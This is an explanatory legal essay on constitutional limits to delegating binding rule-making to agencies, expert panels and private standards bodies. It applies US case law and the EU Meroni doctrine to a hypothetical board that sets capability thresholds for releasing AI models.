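# Legal limits on delegating binding rule-setting to expert and private bodies

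## What it means to delegate a binding rule

In public law, a legislature delegates when it gives another body the power to make decisions that the legislature could have made itself. Much of the technical law governing modern industry is made this way. For example, the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a limit on ozone in the air that protects public health, and the agency chose the number. Constitutions and treaties limit how much power a legislature may delegate and to whom, and courts enforce those limits. The limits now matter for artificial intelligence because several laws and bills depend on an AI threshold, a level of computing power or measured capability above which legal duties or a ban apply to an AI model.

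A statute is a law passed by a legislature. An agency is a government body, such as the EPA, that carries out statutes and often has power under them to issue regulations, which bind the public much as statutes do. An expert panel is a group of specialists whom a government convenes for their knowledge, and who usually keep their jobs in universities or industry. A private standards body is a non-governmental organisation, often with industry funding, that writes technical specifications. A private standard is voluntary unless the law makes it a binding rule, which those it covers must obey or face a legal penalty.

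### From advice to binding rule

Two bodies with the same members and knowledge can hold very different amounts of power, depending on the legal effect of their conclusions.

An expert or private body has the least power when it can only give advice. The US government has many advisory committees, which let experts and affected parties exchange policy ideas and make recommendations, according to Marchsteiner in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Congress declared in the U.S. Code that the function of these committees "should be advisory only" and that the official or agency involved decides, so an official may act against the advice. Congress still worried about capture, so any bill that creates such a committee must require a balanced membership and guard against improper influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members.

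Congress can make advice harder to ignore by requiring the official to respond to it. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must set limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel Congress created in 1977, reviews the agency's work, and the agency must explain any important departure from the panel's recommendation. The head of the EPA appoints the panel's members, but they have still sharply criticised several of the agency's decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science*.

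In October 2006 the panel's 23 ozone reviewers unanimously advised a limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, down from 0.08. In 2008 the agency chose 0.075. Several states and environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that limit in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). It did so on the narrow ground that the panel had never made clear whether its ceiling of 0.070 rested on a scientific finding that people would probably suffer harm at that level, or on its own view of how much protection is enough. If the panel had made the scientific finding, the agency would have had to answer it with scientific reasons, and citing uncertainty in general terms would not have been enough. The agency's view prevailed over the panel's on how much protection is enough.

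That distinction applies to any numerical safety limit. Scientists know of no concentration below which ozone is harmless, so measurement alone could not have produced a limit of 0.070 or 0.075. Someone had to decide how much risk to accept. Similarly, a capability test for AI models may show that a model gives a novice more help with a pathogen than last year's model did, but someone must still decide how much help is too much.

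A body has more power when it writes the rule and an agency can only accept the text or send it back. Congress set up such an arrangement for the electricity grid in 2005. Under the U.S. Code, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies one organisation to write reliability standards for the high-voltage network. That organisation is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit that Congress declared is not part of the US government. According to FERC, a NERC committee appoints a drafting team with the necessary technical expertise for each standard, and the team works from engineering criteria and actual data. NERC then files the text with FERC, which may approve it if it finds the standard just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but may not defer to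 NERC on how a standard affects competition.

Once the commission approves a standard, every user, owner and operator of the network must comply with it. If the commission disapproves, it returns the text for further work. It can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem, but NERC still drafts it. How much power this leaves with NERC, a private body, depends a good deal on how closely the commission reviews the standards.

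A body has the most power when its decision becomes law as soon as it has followed the required procedure. Agencies routinely have this power. The EPA's figure of 0.075, for example, did not need a vote in Congress. Private bodies almost never have it. In the 1930s Congress tried to give the force of law to wage and hour agreements between the largest coal producers and their workers, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1936.

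### Why legislatures delegate technical lines

The obvious reason to delegate is expertise. Congressional offices have small staffs that must cover every subject, while an agency can employ people who spend their careers on one. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, adds a second reason: agencies can revise a definition more quickly and easily than Congress can amend a statute, because opponents have more chances to stop a bill. Agency revision can still be slow. An American agency must normally publish its proposal, take public comments and respond to them, which takes from several months to several years, though it can skip steps for good cause.

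Speed of revision matters because technical thresholds become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which its regulations defined by the number of theoretical operations a machine could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed that threshold. The Clinton administration raised it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers, until the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls did little. This threshold was already set by regulation, so delegating a threshold to an agency does not solve the problem unless the agency can also change what is measured.

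AI thresholds are prone to the same drift. California and New York both apply their AI safety laws to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only a handful of models had passed that threshold by mid-2025 and that 239 will have done so by 2030. By then, the threshold would no longer single out the most advanced systems. Better algorithms cause the opposite error, because they let developers build dangerous models with too little computing power to reach the threshold. Sexton therefore wants a threshold that officials can change, preferably one based on what models can do.

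A legislature can delegate part of a definition and keep the rest. In 2024 California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed. It would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and at a cost above $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but changing the cost threshold would have required a new statute.

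### Why courts police delegation

The American case against open-ended delegation begins with the opening clause of Article I of the Constitution, which says that "all legislative Powers herein granted shall be vested in a Congress". In *Article I, Section 1*, Eskridge and Rao agree on the clause's history but disagree about what follows from it. Rao, a federal appeals judge, argues that the clause protects self-government, because laws take their legitimacy from the consent of voters, who can remove a legislator but not an expert such as a toxicologist. She adds that members of a large assembly have to bargain with one another, which pushes them towards laws of general benefit, and that a faction finds an assembly harder to capture than a small office.

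Eskridge, a law professor at Yale, accepts that delegation lets Congress pass hard questions to people nobody elected. But he reads the clause as making Congress the supreme lawmaker, with the power to delegate, and thinks courts should hold the delegate to the limits Congress set. He thinks strictly enforcing a ban on delegation would greatly burden government. Much of the disagreement is about whether choosing a figure to achieve an aim Congress has stated counts as making law or carrying it out. Rao herself concedes that the line is hard to draw. The ozone limit illustrates the difficulty, because setting it involved both interpreting lung studies and deciding how much harm was acceptable.

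Rule-makers may also act out of self-interest, and this concern is greatest when they are private. When a few firms write the rules for their industry, they gain power over their competitors' property. The Supreme Court has treated this as a threat to due process, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary loss of liberty or property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). The problem is acute in AI because many of the people who know most about testing advanced models work for the companies that sell them. An employee whose firm has released a model that scores 65 on some test has a reason to favour a legal limit of 66.

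### A board of nine specialists

Suppose a legislature passes a statute that bans the release of any AI model scoring above a threshold on a test of dangerous capabilities. The statute creates a board of nine specialists and leaves the threshold to them. After studying the evidence, the board sets it at 70 out of 100. A developer whose next model scores 74 may not release it, even though no legislator voted on the threshold of 70.

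A limit based on a capability score is harsher on developers than one based on computing power. A developer can estimate computing power before training begins, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, so the developer learns that it can't sell the model only after paying to build it. That gives the company a strong reason to sue, and its lawyers would challenge both the number and the board's power to set it.

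The board is hypothetical, but the idea is close to current politics. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, none of them yet law. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration was already licensing models in practice, under a framework it had not published.

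Whether the nine may lawfully set the score depends on five features of the statute, each of which raises its own legal question.

| Feature | How the statute might vary | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Set a safe score", or a list of the harms and factors that the board must weigh | Has the legislature given enough guidance? |
| Appointment and removal | The President picks the nine and can dismiss them, or outside bodies pick them for fixed terms | Do the nine hold public office, and how independent of the President may they be? |
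| Agency approval | The score binds once the board votes, or only after an agency approves it | If the board is private, does an agency truly control it? |
| Enforcement | An agency investigates and fines developers, or the board does | May a private body punish those who break its rules? |
| Court review | Judges defer to the board's judgement, or decide afresh | How much of the board's decision will a court re-examine? |

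The features interact. If the nine sit on the board of a private corporation, American courts look for a federal agency with authority over them, because the private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving a private body governmental power without supervision. An agency's power to veto the score might be enough supervision. If the nine are federal appointees, that doctrine does not apply, but two other questions arise. Congress must have supplied an "intelligible principle", the guidance that the nondelegation doctrine requires when Congress gives power to a public body. The nine may also be Officers of the United States, people in continuing federal positions with significant authority, whose appointment must follow the Constitution's rules. The Congressional Research Service points out that a statute declaring a body private does not bind a court on the constitutional question.

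Courts review two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what the statute means, such as whether "release" covers a model that a company uses only inside its own offices. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, federal judges decide such questions for themselves. The second is whether the board had rational grounds for choosing 70 over 65. The judges in the ozone case gave the EPA wide latitude on a choice like that and refused to settle a dispute among experts.

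A legislature could avoid most of this by making the board purely advisory, but an official under commercial or political pressure could then choose 80 despite the board's advice.

### Different starting points in the United States and the European Union

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and contains no clause on delegating it. Judges developed the requirements of guidance and supervision case by case, so the law can change when the Supreme Court's membership changes.

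Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly allows the legislature to empower the European Commission, the EU's executive, to supplement or amend the non-essential parts of a law. The EU's Court of Justice has developed a stricter test for delegation to other bodies, the Meroni doctrine, under which they may receive clearly defined and reviewable executive powers but no wide discretion over policy. An American lawyer assessing the board of nine would first ask how the statute guides and supervises it, while a European lawyer would first ask why the Commission is not making the decision. The EU's AI Act follows the European pattern. A scientific panel may alert the Commission to a model it considers a systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to designate the model and may amend the Act's computing-power threshold.

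## How much rule-making power Congress may give a government agency

The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to transfer its legislative power to another body. Nobody applies it literally, because officials who carry out a statute always have to decide something the statute left open. The Supreme Court therefore needed a way to distinguish such decisions from lawmaking, and it adopted one in 1928 in a dispute over a tariff on a chemical.

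### The intelligible principle test

Congress had set the duty on imported barium dioxide at four cents a pound. It also let the President raise or lower the rate by up to half if he found this necessary to equalise production costs between the United States and competing countries. J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co., which had to pay the duty, argued that Congress had less freedom to delegate its power to tax than its other powers.

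Chief Justice Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected the argument. He reasoned that Congress may seek help from the other branches to get the effect it intends, and may leave them the details of carrying out a law. But it must give them an "intelligible principle" to follow, and an official who follows one is executing the law. If Congress grants power without such a principle, it has given away its lawmaking power, as Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court's latest major ruling on the subject.

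The test leaves open how much guidance is enough. Justice Scalia observed that no statute can be entirely precise, so the argument is about degree rather than principle. Judges have been reluctant to overrule Congress on a matter of degree. In almost a century, the Court has found only two grants of power that failed the test, both in 1935 and both in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a law meant to lift the economy out of the Depression.

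In *Panama Refining*, the challenged provision let the President ban the transport of certain petroleum products. The Act listed some general aims, such as reducing unemployment and conserving natural resources, but Gray (2022) notes that it did not specify when the President should act. Those aims could conflict, since a ban might conserve oil but put oil workers out of work. In *Schechter Poultry*, the President could approve "codes of fair competition" for trades and industries throughout the country, guided by little more than the aims of rehabilitating and expanding the economy.

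The Court has since upheld grants that sound nearly as loose. In 1943 it accepted regulation of broadcasting in the "public interest", and in 1944 it accepted "just and reasonable" gas rates and wartime price controls that an administrator judged "generally fair and equitable". These phrases passed because the justices read them in context. In the broadcasting case, they took the meaning of "public interest" from the Act's purpose and other requirements, and denied that it meant the general welfare. A judge who reads this way can nearly always find something elsewhere in the statute to give a vague phrase some meaning. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (November 2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

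### Air-quality limits and the question of how much is too much

The closest precedent for an AI threshold is the Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). Like the later ozone dispute, it concerned the instruction that air-quality limits be "requisite" to protect public health. In 1997 the EPA tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles, and a trucking association, other companies and three states sued.

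The D.C. Circuit agreed with the challengers that the EPA was exercising legislative power. Neither pollutant has a harmless level, and the judges said the agency had no determinate criterion for deciding how much was too much. They sent the limits back to the EPA and suggested that it might save the statute by reading its own power more narrowly.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia's opinion said the statute covers a discrete set of pollutants and requires the EPA to use published criteria that reflect the latest science. The EPA must find the highest concentration of each pollutant that public health can tolerate, then set the limit lower to leave a safety margin. The statute's word "requisite" means sufficient but no more than necessary, so the EPA breaks the law if its limit is either too strict or too lax. The Court also held that the EPA may not weigh the cost of compliance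 when it sets a limit, which removes one large source of discretion.

Scalia wrote that the guidance Congress owes an agency grows with the power it confers. Congress need not tell the EPA how to define "country elevators", a kind of grain store exempt from one rule, but it must give substantial guidance on air limits that affect the whole economy. Even then, the Court had never required Congress to specify how much harm is too much. In 1991 it had upheld a law that let the Attorney General put a drug under criminal controls to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety", although Congress had not defined how imminent or how hazardous the threat had to be. A wartime law let agencies recover "excess profits" from government contractors without defining how much profit was excessive.

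The justices also rejected the D.C. Circuit's proposed remedy. An agency cannot cure an invalid delegation by promising to use only part of the power. If Congress has set no standard, an agency that chooses which part to use is setting the standard itself, which is lawmaking that the Constitution forbids to agencies.

Both holdings apply directly to the board of nine. Congress would not have to write the score of 70, or a formula that produces it, into the statute. A developer could object that risk rises gradually with capability and that no evidence singles out 70, but the same was true of ozone. If the statute gave the board no guidance, however, the board could not fix that by publishing a careful framework of its own, because the guidance has to come from Congress.

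### When a court narrows the statute instead

A court, unlike an agency, can keep a broad statute within the Constitution by giving it a narrower meaning. The Supreme Court came close to doing this in 1980, in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. Congress had told the Secretary of Labor to set the exposure limit that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no worker's health suffers material harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which acts for the Secretary, had a general policy of presuming that no level of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and of setting the limit as low as technology and the industry's finances allowed.

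On that basis OSHA cut the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. It had not found that exposure at 10 ppm had ever caused leukaemia, and inferred the danger from a series of assumptions. It invited public comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

No opinion won a majority. Four justices read the word "safe" elsewhere in the Act to mean something less than free of all risk. They concluded that the Secretary must find, before setting any limit, that workers face a significant risk and that a change would reduce it. The finding need not approach scientific certainty, but OSHA had not made it, so they held the new limit invalid. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. He would have struck down the provision itself as it applied to substances with no known safe level, because the word "feasible"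 did not indicate how much safety the Secretary should require.

The word "requisite" in the air-quality law already limited how far the agency could go. The benzene provision tied the limit to what industry could manage, and the four justices read the missing threshold into it. According to *Whitman*, even Rehnquist would have upheld the benzene provision if it had barred the agency from considering costs, as the air-quality law does. A statute that requires a board to weigh safety against economic cost is therefore more open to doubt than one that requires it to consider safety alone.

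The benzene decision left the statute in force but found that the agency had less power than it had assumed. A court could strike down an AI board's threshold in the same way. For example, the board might presume that every highly capable model was dangerous until the developer proved otherwise, and set the permitted score as low as the industry could bear. A court might well ask where Congress had put that burden of proof on developers, and the board would need to point to the text of the statute.

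### Consumers' Research and the refusal to require a number

In 1996 Congress ordered telecommunications companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate they pay by dividing the fund's projected costs by the companies' projected revenue. A private corporation helps make the projections. For the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2%, so a company expecting $100 million in revenue owed $25.2 million, which it could pass on to its customers.

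Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, asked the FCC to set the rate at zero, and sued when it did not. A telecommunications company and several consumers joined the suit. They argued that the payments were taxes, and that Congress may let an agency raise a tax only if the statute sets a rate, a ceiling or an equivalent numerical limit. This one set none. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in 2024, holding that the combination of Congress's grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the private corporation was unconstitutional.

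The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Writing for the majority, Justice Kagan asked whether Congress had made clear the "general policy" that the agency must pursue and the "boundaries" of its authority. The standards must also be definite enough for judges and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed them. This test does not require a numerical limit. The majority pointed out that requiring one would threaten the laws that fund the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators, and would not restrain agencies. Under such a rule, a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass, while a law with tight limits expressed in words would fail.

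Congress did limit how much the FCC may raise, by requiring the amount to be "sufficient" to pay for the programme. Kagan read the word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if 500 pizzas arrive. The maximum would mean little if the FCC could make the programme as lavish as it liked, so the majority also considered what the money was for. Congress had named the beneficiaries and confined the subsidies to services that are essential to education, health or safety, affordable, and already used by a substantial majority of households.

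The challengers objected that the statute describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the FCC redefines from time to time. Kagan answered that a programme limited to a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC may subsidise different services as technology changes, as long as each meets the same criteria. This is the most useful part of the decision for anyone drafting an AI threshold, because it allows an agency to keep revising a technical definition under fixed statutory criteria.

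### What the dissenters would require

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, started from the majority's premises that only Congress may legislate, that the test must prevent Congress from handing an agency a "blank check", and that a greater power needs more guidance. He argued that taxation is among the greatest powers of government, and that these payments are a tax because companies must make them to support a government programme and get no special benefit in return.

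Gorsuch next argued from history that the Court had never let an agency levy a domestic tax unless Congress had fixed the rate. In the few cases where Congress had capped the total instead, he wrote, it was taxing property directly. The 1996 law had neither a rate nor a cap, and Gorsuch denied that its criteria limited the tax as either would, because Congress had only told the FCC to "consider" them and they could conflict. Borrowing a line from Scalia, he compared weighing them to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% in 2025, with no change in the statute.

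The majority disputed almost every step of Gorsuch's argument after the points both sides accepted. The Court had already refused to create a special rule for taxes, in *Hampton* and in a unanimous 1989 ruling. The majority called the line between a tax and a fee a "morass" that judges had no need to enter. It read each criterion as mandatory, so the FCC could not trade one away for another. On growth, it started from 1999, when all the programmes were running, and found that charges had risen only from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion after inflation. Gorsuch conceded that the rate had risen partly because the telephone revenue on which companies pay had fallen.

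Gorsuch had a strong point about the text, though. For nearly two decades the FCC had said that it had to consider every criterion but did not have to find that each was met. The majority upheld the law by reading it more narrowly than the agency had, much as the four justices had done with benzene. Gorsuch also answered the $5 trillion example, arguing that no member of Congress would vote for such a figure because they would have to defend it to voters.

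The demand for a rate or a cap applies to taxes, and a ban on releasing an AI model isn't a tax. Gorsuch's wider view of delegation would still matter to the board. He set it out in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), dissenting from a decision that let the Attorney General determine how a sex-offender registration law applied to people convicted before it passed. There he argued for older limits that he thinks the modern test has displaced:

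- Congress may set the policy and leave the executive to "fill up the details".
- It may make a rule depend on a fact that the executive has to find.
- It may assign the other branches tasks that are not legislative in the first place, including some in foreign affairs, where the President has constitutional powers of his own.

He regards *Hampton* as an example of fact-finding because the President could change the tariff only within fixed numerical limits and only after finding a difference in production costs.

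After *Gundy*, four justices seemed willing to revive the doctrine. One of them, Chief Justice Roberts, joined the majority in 2025. His vote does not show whether he would keep the current test, because the challengers said they could win under it and did not ask the Court to replace it.

Justice Kavanaugh also joined the majority, and he explained in a separate opinion why a conservative judge might prefer a permissive test. A strict one could shrink the President's power to carry out the law. He thought other doctrines had already eased many of the concerns about broad delegation, including the end of judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes and the rule that Congress must clearly authorise major regulations. He added that nondelegation has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy. The government might make this argument about AI, and it would have a better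 case for export controls on a model than for a ban on selling one to American customers.

Kavanaugh worried mainly about agencies whose heads the President cannot dismiss at will, because voters have no elected official to hold responsible for what those agencies do. He suggested either letting the President dismiss the heads at will or applying a stricter nondelegation test to such agencies, perhaps by requiring Congress to approve their rules. If the nine specialists served fixed terms and were protected from dismissal, he might reject a mandate that he would otherwise accept.

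### The refrigerant case

Challengers in a case about refrigerants soon asked the Court to replace the test. In 2020 Congress ordered cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that trap heat in the atmosphere. It set the schedule itself, requiring production and consumption to fall in steps to 15% of their earlier level by 2036. Companies need allowances from the EPA to make or import the gases, and the agency must first meet the needs of six listed uses, such as some semiconductor manufacturing and critical military purposes. The challengers argued that Congress had not told the EPA how to distribute 98% of the allowances, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Asked to Settle Refrigerants Regulation Dispute* (2026). The EPA gave most of them to existing companies based on their past market share.

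RMS of Georgia, a refrigerant company, challenged the EPA's allocation rule for 2024 to 2028. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in August 2025. It noted that Congress had capped the total and confined the EPA to one industry. Congress had also modelled the law on an earlier programme for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, under which the EPA had allocated allowances by market share. When the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the government replied in *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) that the law would pass any test a justice had proposed.

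On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reasons (Clark 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). Such a refusal sets no precedent. Four justices must vote to hear a case, so either the three who dissented in 2025 could not find a fourth vote or they did not want to hear this case.

The refrigerant law gives less support to an AI board than the air-quality law does. Congress chose the limits on refrigerants and left the EPA to allocate them, whereas the AI statute would let the board choose the limit. The D.C. Circuit was also able to fill a gap in the refrigerant law by looking at how the EPA had run the earlier programme. No American regulator has a comparable record of setting capability limits for AI models, so a court would have to find guidance for the board in the new statute.

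### Three mandates for the AI board

The table compares three of the many ways Congress could write the board's instructions. It assumes that the board's nine members are federal appointees whom the President can dismiss. The right-hand column is a prediction based on Gorsuch's opinions, since he has not ruled on a law of this kind.

| Instruction to the board | Under current law | Under Gorsuch's approach |
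|---|---|---|
| Set the maximum score "in the public interest" | Probably valid if the rest of the statute gives the phrase content | Invalid |
| Set the score "requisite to protect the public from serious harm", with an adequate margin of safety | Valid | Probably invalid |
| Set the score by reference to listed harms and factors | Valid | Valid if the factors lead to a finding of fact, doubtful if the board must balance them |

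The Supreme Court has upheld the standard "in the public interest" several times, but always in a statute that gave the phrase meaning. If Congress passed a one-page AI law with no stated purpose and no criteria beyond this phrase, a court would have little to help it interpret the phrase, and the board would have power over a large industry. That would be close to the delegations the Court struck down in 1935. Gorsuch would reject the phrase even in a longer statute. He accepts that it may have a concrete meaning in broadcasting, where the government must allocate a limited number of frequencies, but not that this meaning carries over to a new field.

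The second instruction copies the language of the air-quality law. "Serious harm" is vaguer than damage to health from a named pollutant, so a careful drafter would define it, and a court might interpret the law as requiring a finding of significant risk, as in the benzene case. The instruction has a more basic problem under Gorsuch's approach, because how much danger the public should tolerate from AI is the central policy question in such a law, and the answer would be hard to describe as a detail.

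A list of harms and factors is safest under current law, but a longer list would not necessarily satisfy the dissenters. If Congress told the board to weigh public safety, innovation, competition and national strength without saying which matters most, Gorsuch's objection about the line and the rock would apply in full. Congress would do better to ban the release of any model that would enable a person without scientific training to make a weapon capable of killing a thousand people. Congress would then have made the policy choice itself, and the board would determine which models have that ability and what test score corresponds to it. The score of 70 would be the kind of detail that Gorsuch accepts.

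The drawback of such precision is that a model might turn out to be dangerous in a way Congress did not list, and the board could do nothing about it until Congress amended the law. Current doctrine allows more flexibility, since the FCC may add new services that meet fixed criteria. Congress could likewise define the covered harms by their scale and how hard they are to reverse, and let the board add new dangers that meet the definition. The dissenters objected to much the same flexibility in the telephone subsidies, so a drafter who wants to satisfy them would probably have to leave it out.

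## When the body that writes the rules is private

In the mandates compared so far, the nine specialists were federal appointees. If they instead sit on the board of a private corporation, courts may strike down their score even if Congress gave them a precise mandate, because courts apply a further doctrine to private rule-makers. The Congressional Research Service traces this doctrine to two Supreme Court decisions about coal, issued four years apart.

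### The coal code of 1935

In the early 1930s, price-cutting among American coal producers brought low wages, strikes and financial ruin. Congress responded in 1935 with an industry code covering prices, wages and hours, but left the industry to set the wages and hours. Producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal could set maximum hours by contract with representatives of more than half its miners. In each district, producers of more than two-thirds of the local tonnage could set minimum wages in the same way with representatives of a majority of the miners. Every other producer under the code then had to accept the result. Because the producers' share was measured by tonnage rather than by number of companies, a few large firms could bind many small ones.

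In theory a producer could stay outside the code, but Congress put a 15% tax on coal sales and gave most of it back only to producers who joined. The federal government also refused to buy coal from mines that did not comply. The directors of the Carter Coal Company thought the law was unconstitutional but decided to join because the tax might have bankrupted the company, and a shareholder sued.

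The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). It began by finding that the code was compulsory, since a company that joins to escape a ruinous penalty has not really agreed to anything. The labour provisions therefore gave the majority power over "the affairs of an unwilling minority". The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the power had gone to private persons whose interests might be opposed to those of others in the same business. The law presumes that a public official is disinterested, but it could not presume that about coal producers. Some of them competed only with other coal dealers, while others also competed with gas and electricity, and they supported or opposed the code accordingly. Mining coal is a private activity, the Court reasoned, but regulating it is a function of government, and nobody may have the power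 to regulate a competitor's business. It held that the provisions violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. (It also held that wages and hours at a mine were a local matter outside Congress's authority, which was an independent reason to strike them down.)

In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Hughes distinguished two objections that the Court had combined. One was that Congress had transferred governmental power by letting others fix hours and wages "without standards or limitation". The government compared the code to a law that takes effect when a specified event occurs, here an agreement between producers and miners. Hughes answered that, on this theory, Congress could let anyone make law by calling their orders "events".

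Hughes objected on due process grounds that a group of producers and workers was making rules, to suit itself, for people who had never agreed to them. He thought this unfair, and unlawful apart from any question of delegation.

A panel of university AI scientists with no stake in any AI company would largely escape the fairness objection, but its members would still be private people exercising governmental power. A government board whose members owned shares in AI developers would face the fairness objection even though it was a public body.

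### From a growers' vote to the subordination test

Private groups can still have a part in making binding rules, though a tobacco law shows how small that part may be. Buyers at tobacco auctions employed expert graders, while growers often did not know the grade of their crop and sold it too cheaply. Congress authorised the Secretary of Agriculture to set official grades and to require inspection at the auction markets he chose. He could choose a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted approved. At Oxford, North Carolina, officials sent out more than 8,600 ballots, and 1,782 growers voted yes in the main count. Warehouse owners, who had no vote, complained that a small group of growers had legislated for them.

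The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939). Hughes, this time writing for the majority, held that Congress had made the regulation itself and withheld it from markets whose growers did not want it. He had refused to accept a seemingly similar conditional law in the coal case, but the coal producers had written the terms that bound their rivals, whereas the tobacco growers could only accept or refuse an inspection scheme that Congress and the Secretary had designed.

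Congress gave industry a larger role in its second coal law, which it passed in response to *Carter Coal*. About twenty district boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, following statutory criteria such as average costs in the area, and a federal commission could approve, disapprove or modify them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in a few sentences in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). It reasoned that Congress had not entrusted lawmaking to the industry, because the producers "function subordinately" to the commission, which determines the prices and has "authority and surveillance" over the boards.

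The second law put more pressure on producers than the first. It imposed a 19.5% tax on those who stayed out. Competitors again sat on the boards, but the law survived because a public body made the decision.

Courts have read this case to mean that a private body may help make binding rules only if it is subordinate to a government agency that monitors its work and makes the final decision.

It is less clear whether the agency must be able to rewrite a draft it dislikes or only reject it. The coal commission could rewrite drafts, but FERC can only send a reliability standard back to NERC. *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Volokh 2023) recounts a dispute about horse racing that depended partly on this point. Congress had let a private corporation write national rules for thoroughbred racing, with limited review by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit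 struck down this arrangement in 2022. Within six weeks Congress gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, and another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that this had fixed the defect. A careful drafter would therefore let the agency rewrite proposals as well as reject them.

### When approval becomes routine

The Supreme Court considered subordination again in 2025, when it upheld the telephone subsidies in *Consumers' Research*. The challengers objected to the role of the Universal Service Administrative Company, the private corporation that projects the fund's costs and revenues. The FCC appoints the company's directors and approves its budget. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC for guidance when a rule is unclear. Anyone harmed by one of its decisions can seek de novo review, in which the FCC decides the matter afresh without deferring to the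 company.

Projecting revenue means adding up figures that telecommunications companies submit. Projecting costs takes more work, but the FCC has already set the eligibility rules and subsidy formulas. The FCC receives the cost figures at least 60 days before each quarter and the revenue figures at least 30 days before. It reviews them, revises them if necessary, and publishes the rate.

Consumers' Research argued that the company's figures could become law without formal approval, because under one regulation the rate is "deemed approved" 14 days after publication. The Court answered that by then the FCC has already checked the figures and set the rate, so the clause only ends its last chance to change the rate.

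The challengers also argued that the FCC's approval was a rubber stamp. The Court replied that how often the FCC revised the private body's recommendations did not matter legally. It was enough that the recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

Taken literally, this lets an agency approve everything a private body proposes. The Court had a reasonable explanation for refusing to count approvals. According to a brief by former FCC commissioners, the company shares its projections informally before submitting them, so it and the FCC may settle disagreements out of public view. The company's task is also narrow enough that there may be little to disagree about. A judge who looked only at how often the FCC approves the projections could mistake good cooperation for neglect. The rule also makes clear that the FCC is legally responsible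 for the contribution rate.

But an agency that is formally responsible for a rule may not control it. An agency with two engineers and no means of repeating a private body's tests could refuse a proposal, but it would have no basis for doing so, and the private body would in effect make the rule. The facts of *Consumers' Research* also made it an easy case. The Court stressed that the company did accounting and made no policy, whereas a body that proposed how much danger from AI the public should tolerate would be making policy of the most important kind. A later court could rely on that difference to demand closer supervision.

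It would have to explain away part of the 2025 opinion, though. The Court said that the number of rejections had not mattered in *Sunshine Anthracite* either, where the coal boards had proposed the minimum prices at which their competitors could sell. Under current law, then, routine approval probably satisfies the private nondelegation doctrine if the agency has a real power to refuse. It may not satisfy a court that reviews the resulting rule for rationality, because an agency that only signed a proposal may have no reasons of its own to give.

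### Laws that adopt a private standard

A legislature can also make a private rule binding by requiring people to follow a standard that an organisation has already published. For example, building codes adopt electrical codes that an industry association wrote, and some workers' compensation laws use the American Medical Association's standards to measure disability.

The legal risk depends on which edition of a private standard the law adopts. If Congress requires compliance with the 2026 edition, its members can read the text before they vote, and the private organisation's later changes have no legal effect. If Congress requires compliance with whatever edition is current, the organisation can change the law by changing its own document. Volokh calls this dynamic incorporation and says that it can raise a problem under Article I. He doubts that it always gives the outside body federal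 authority, since the body may have written its standard for its own purposes.

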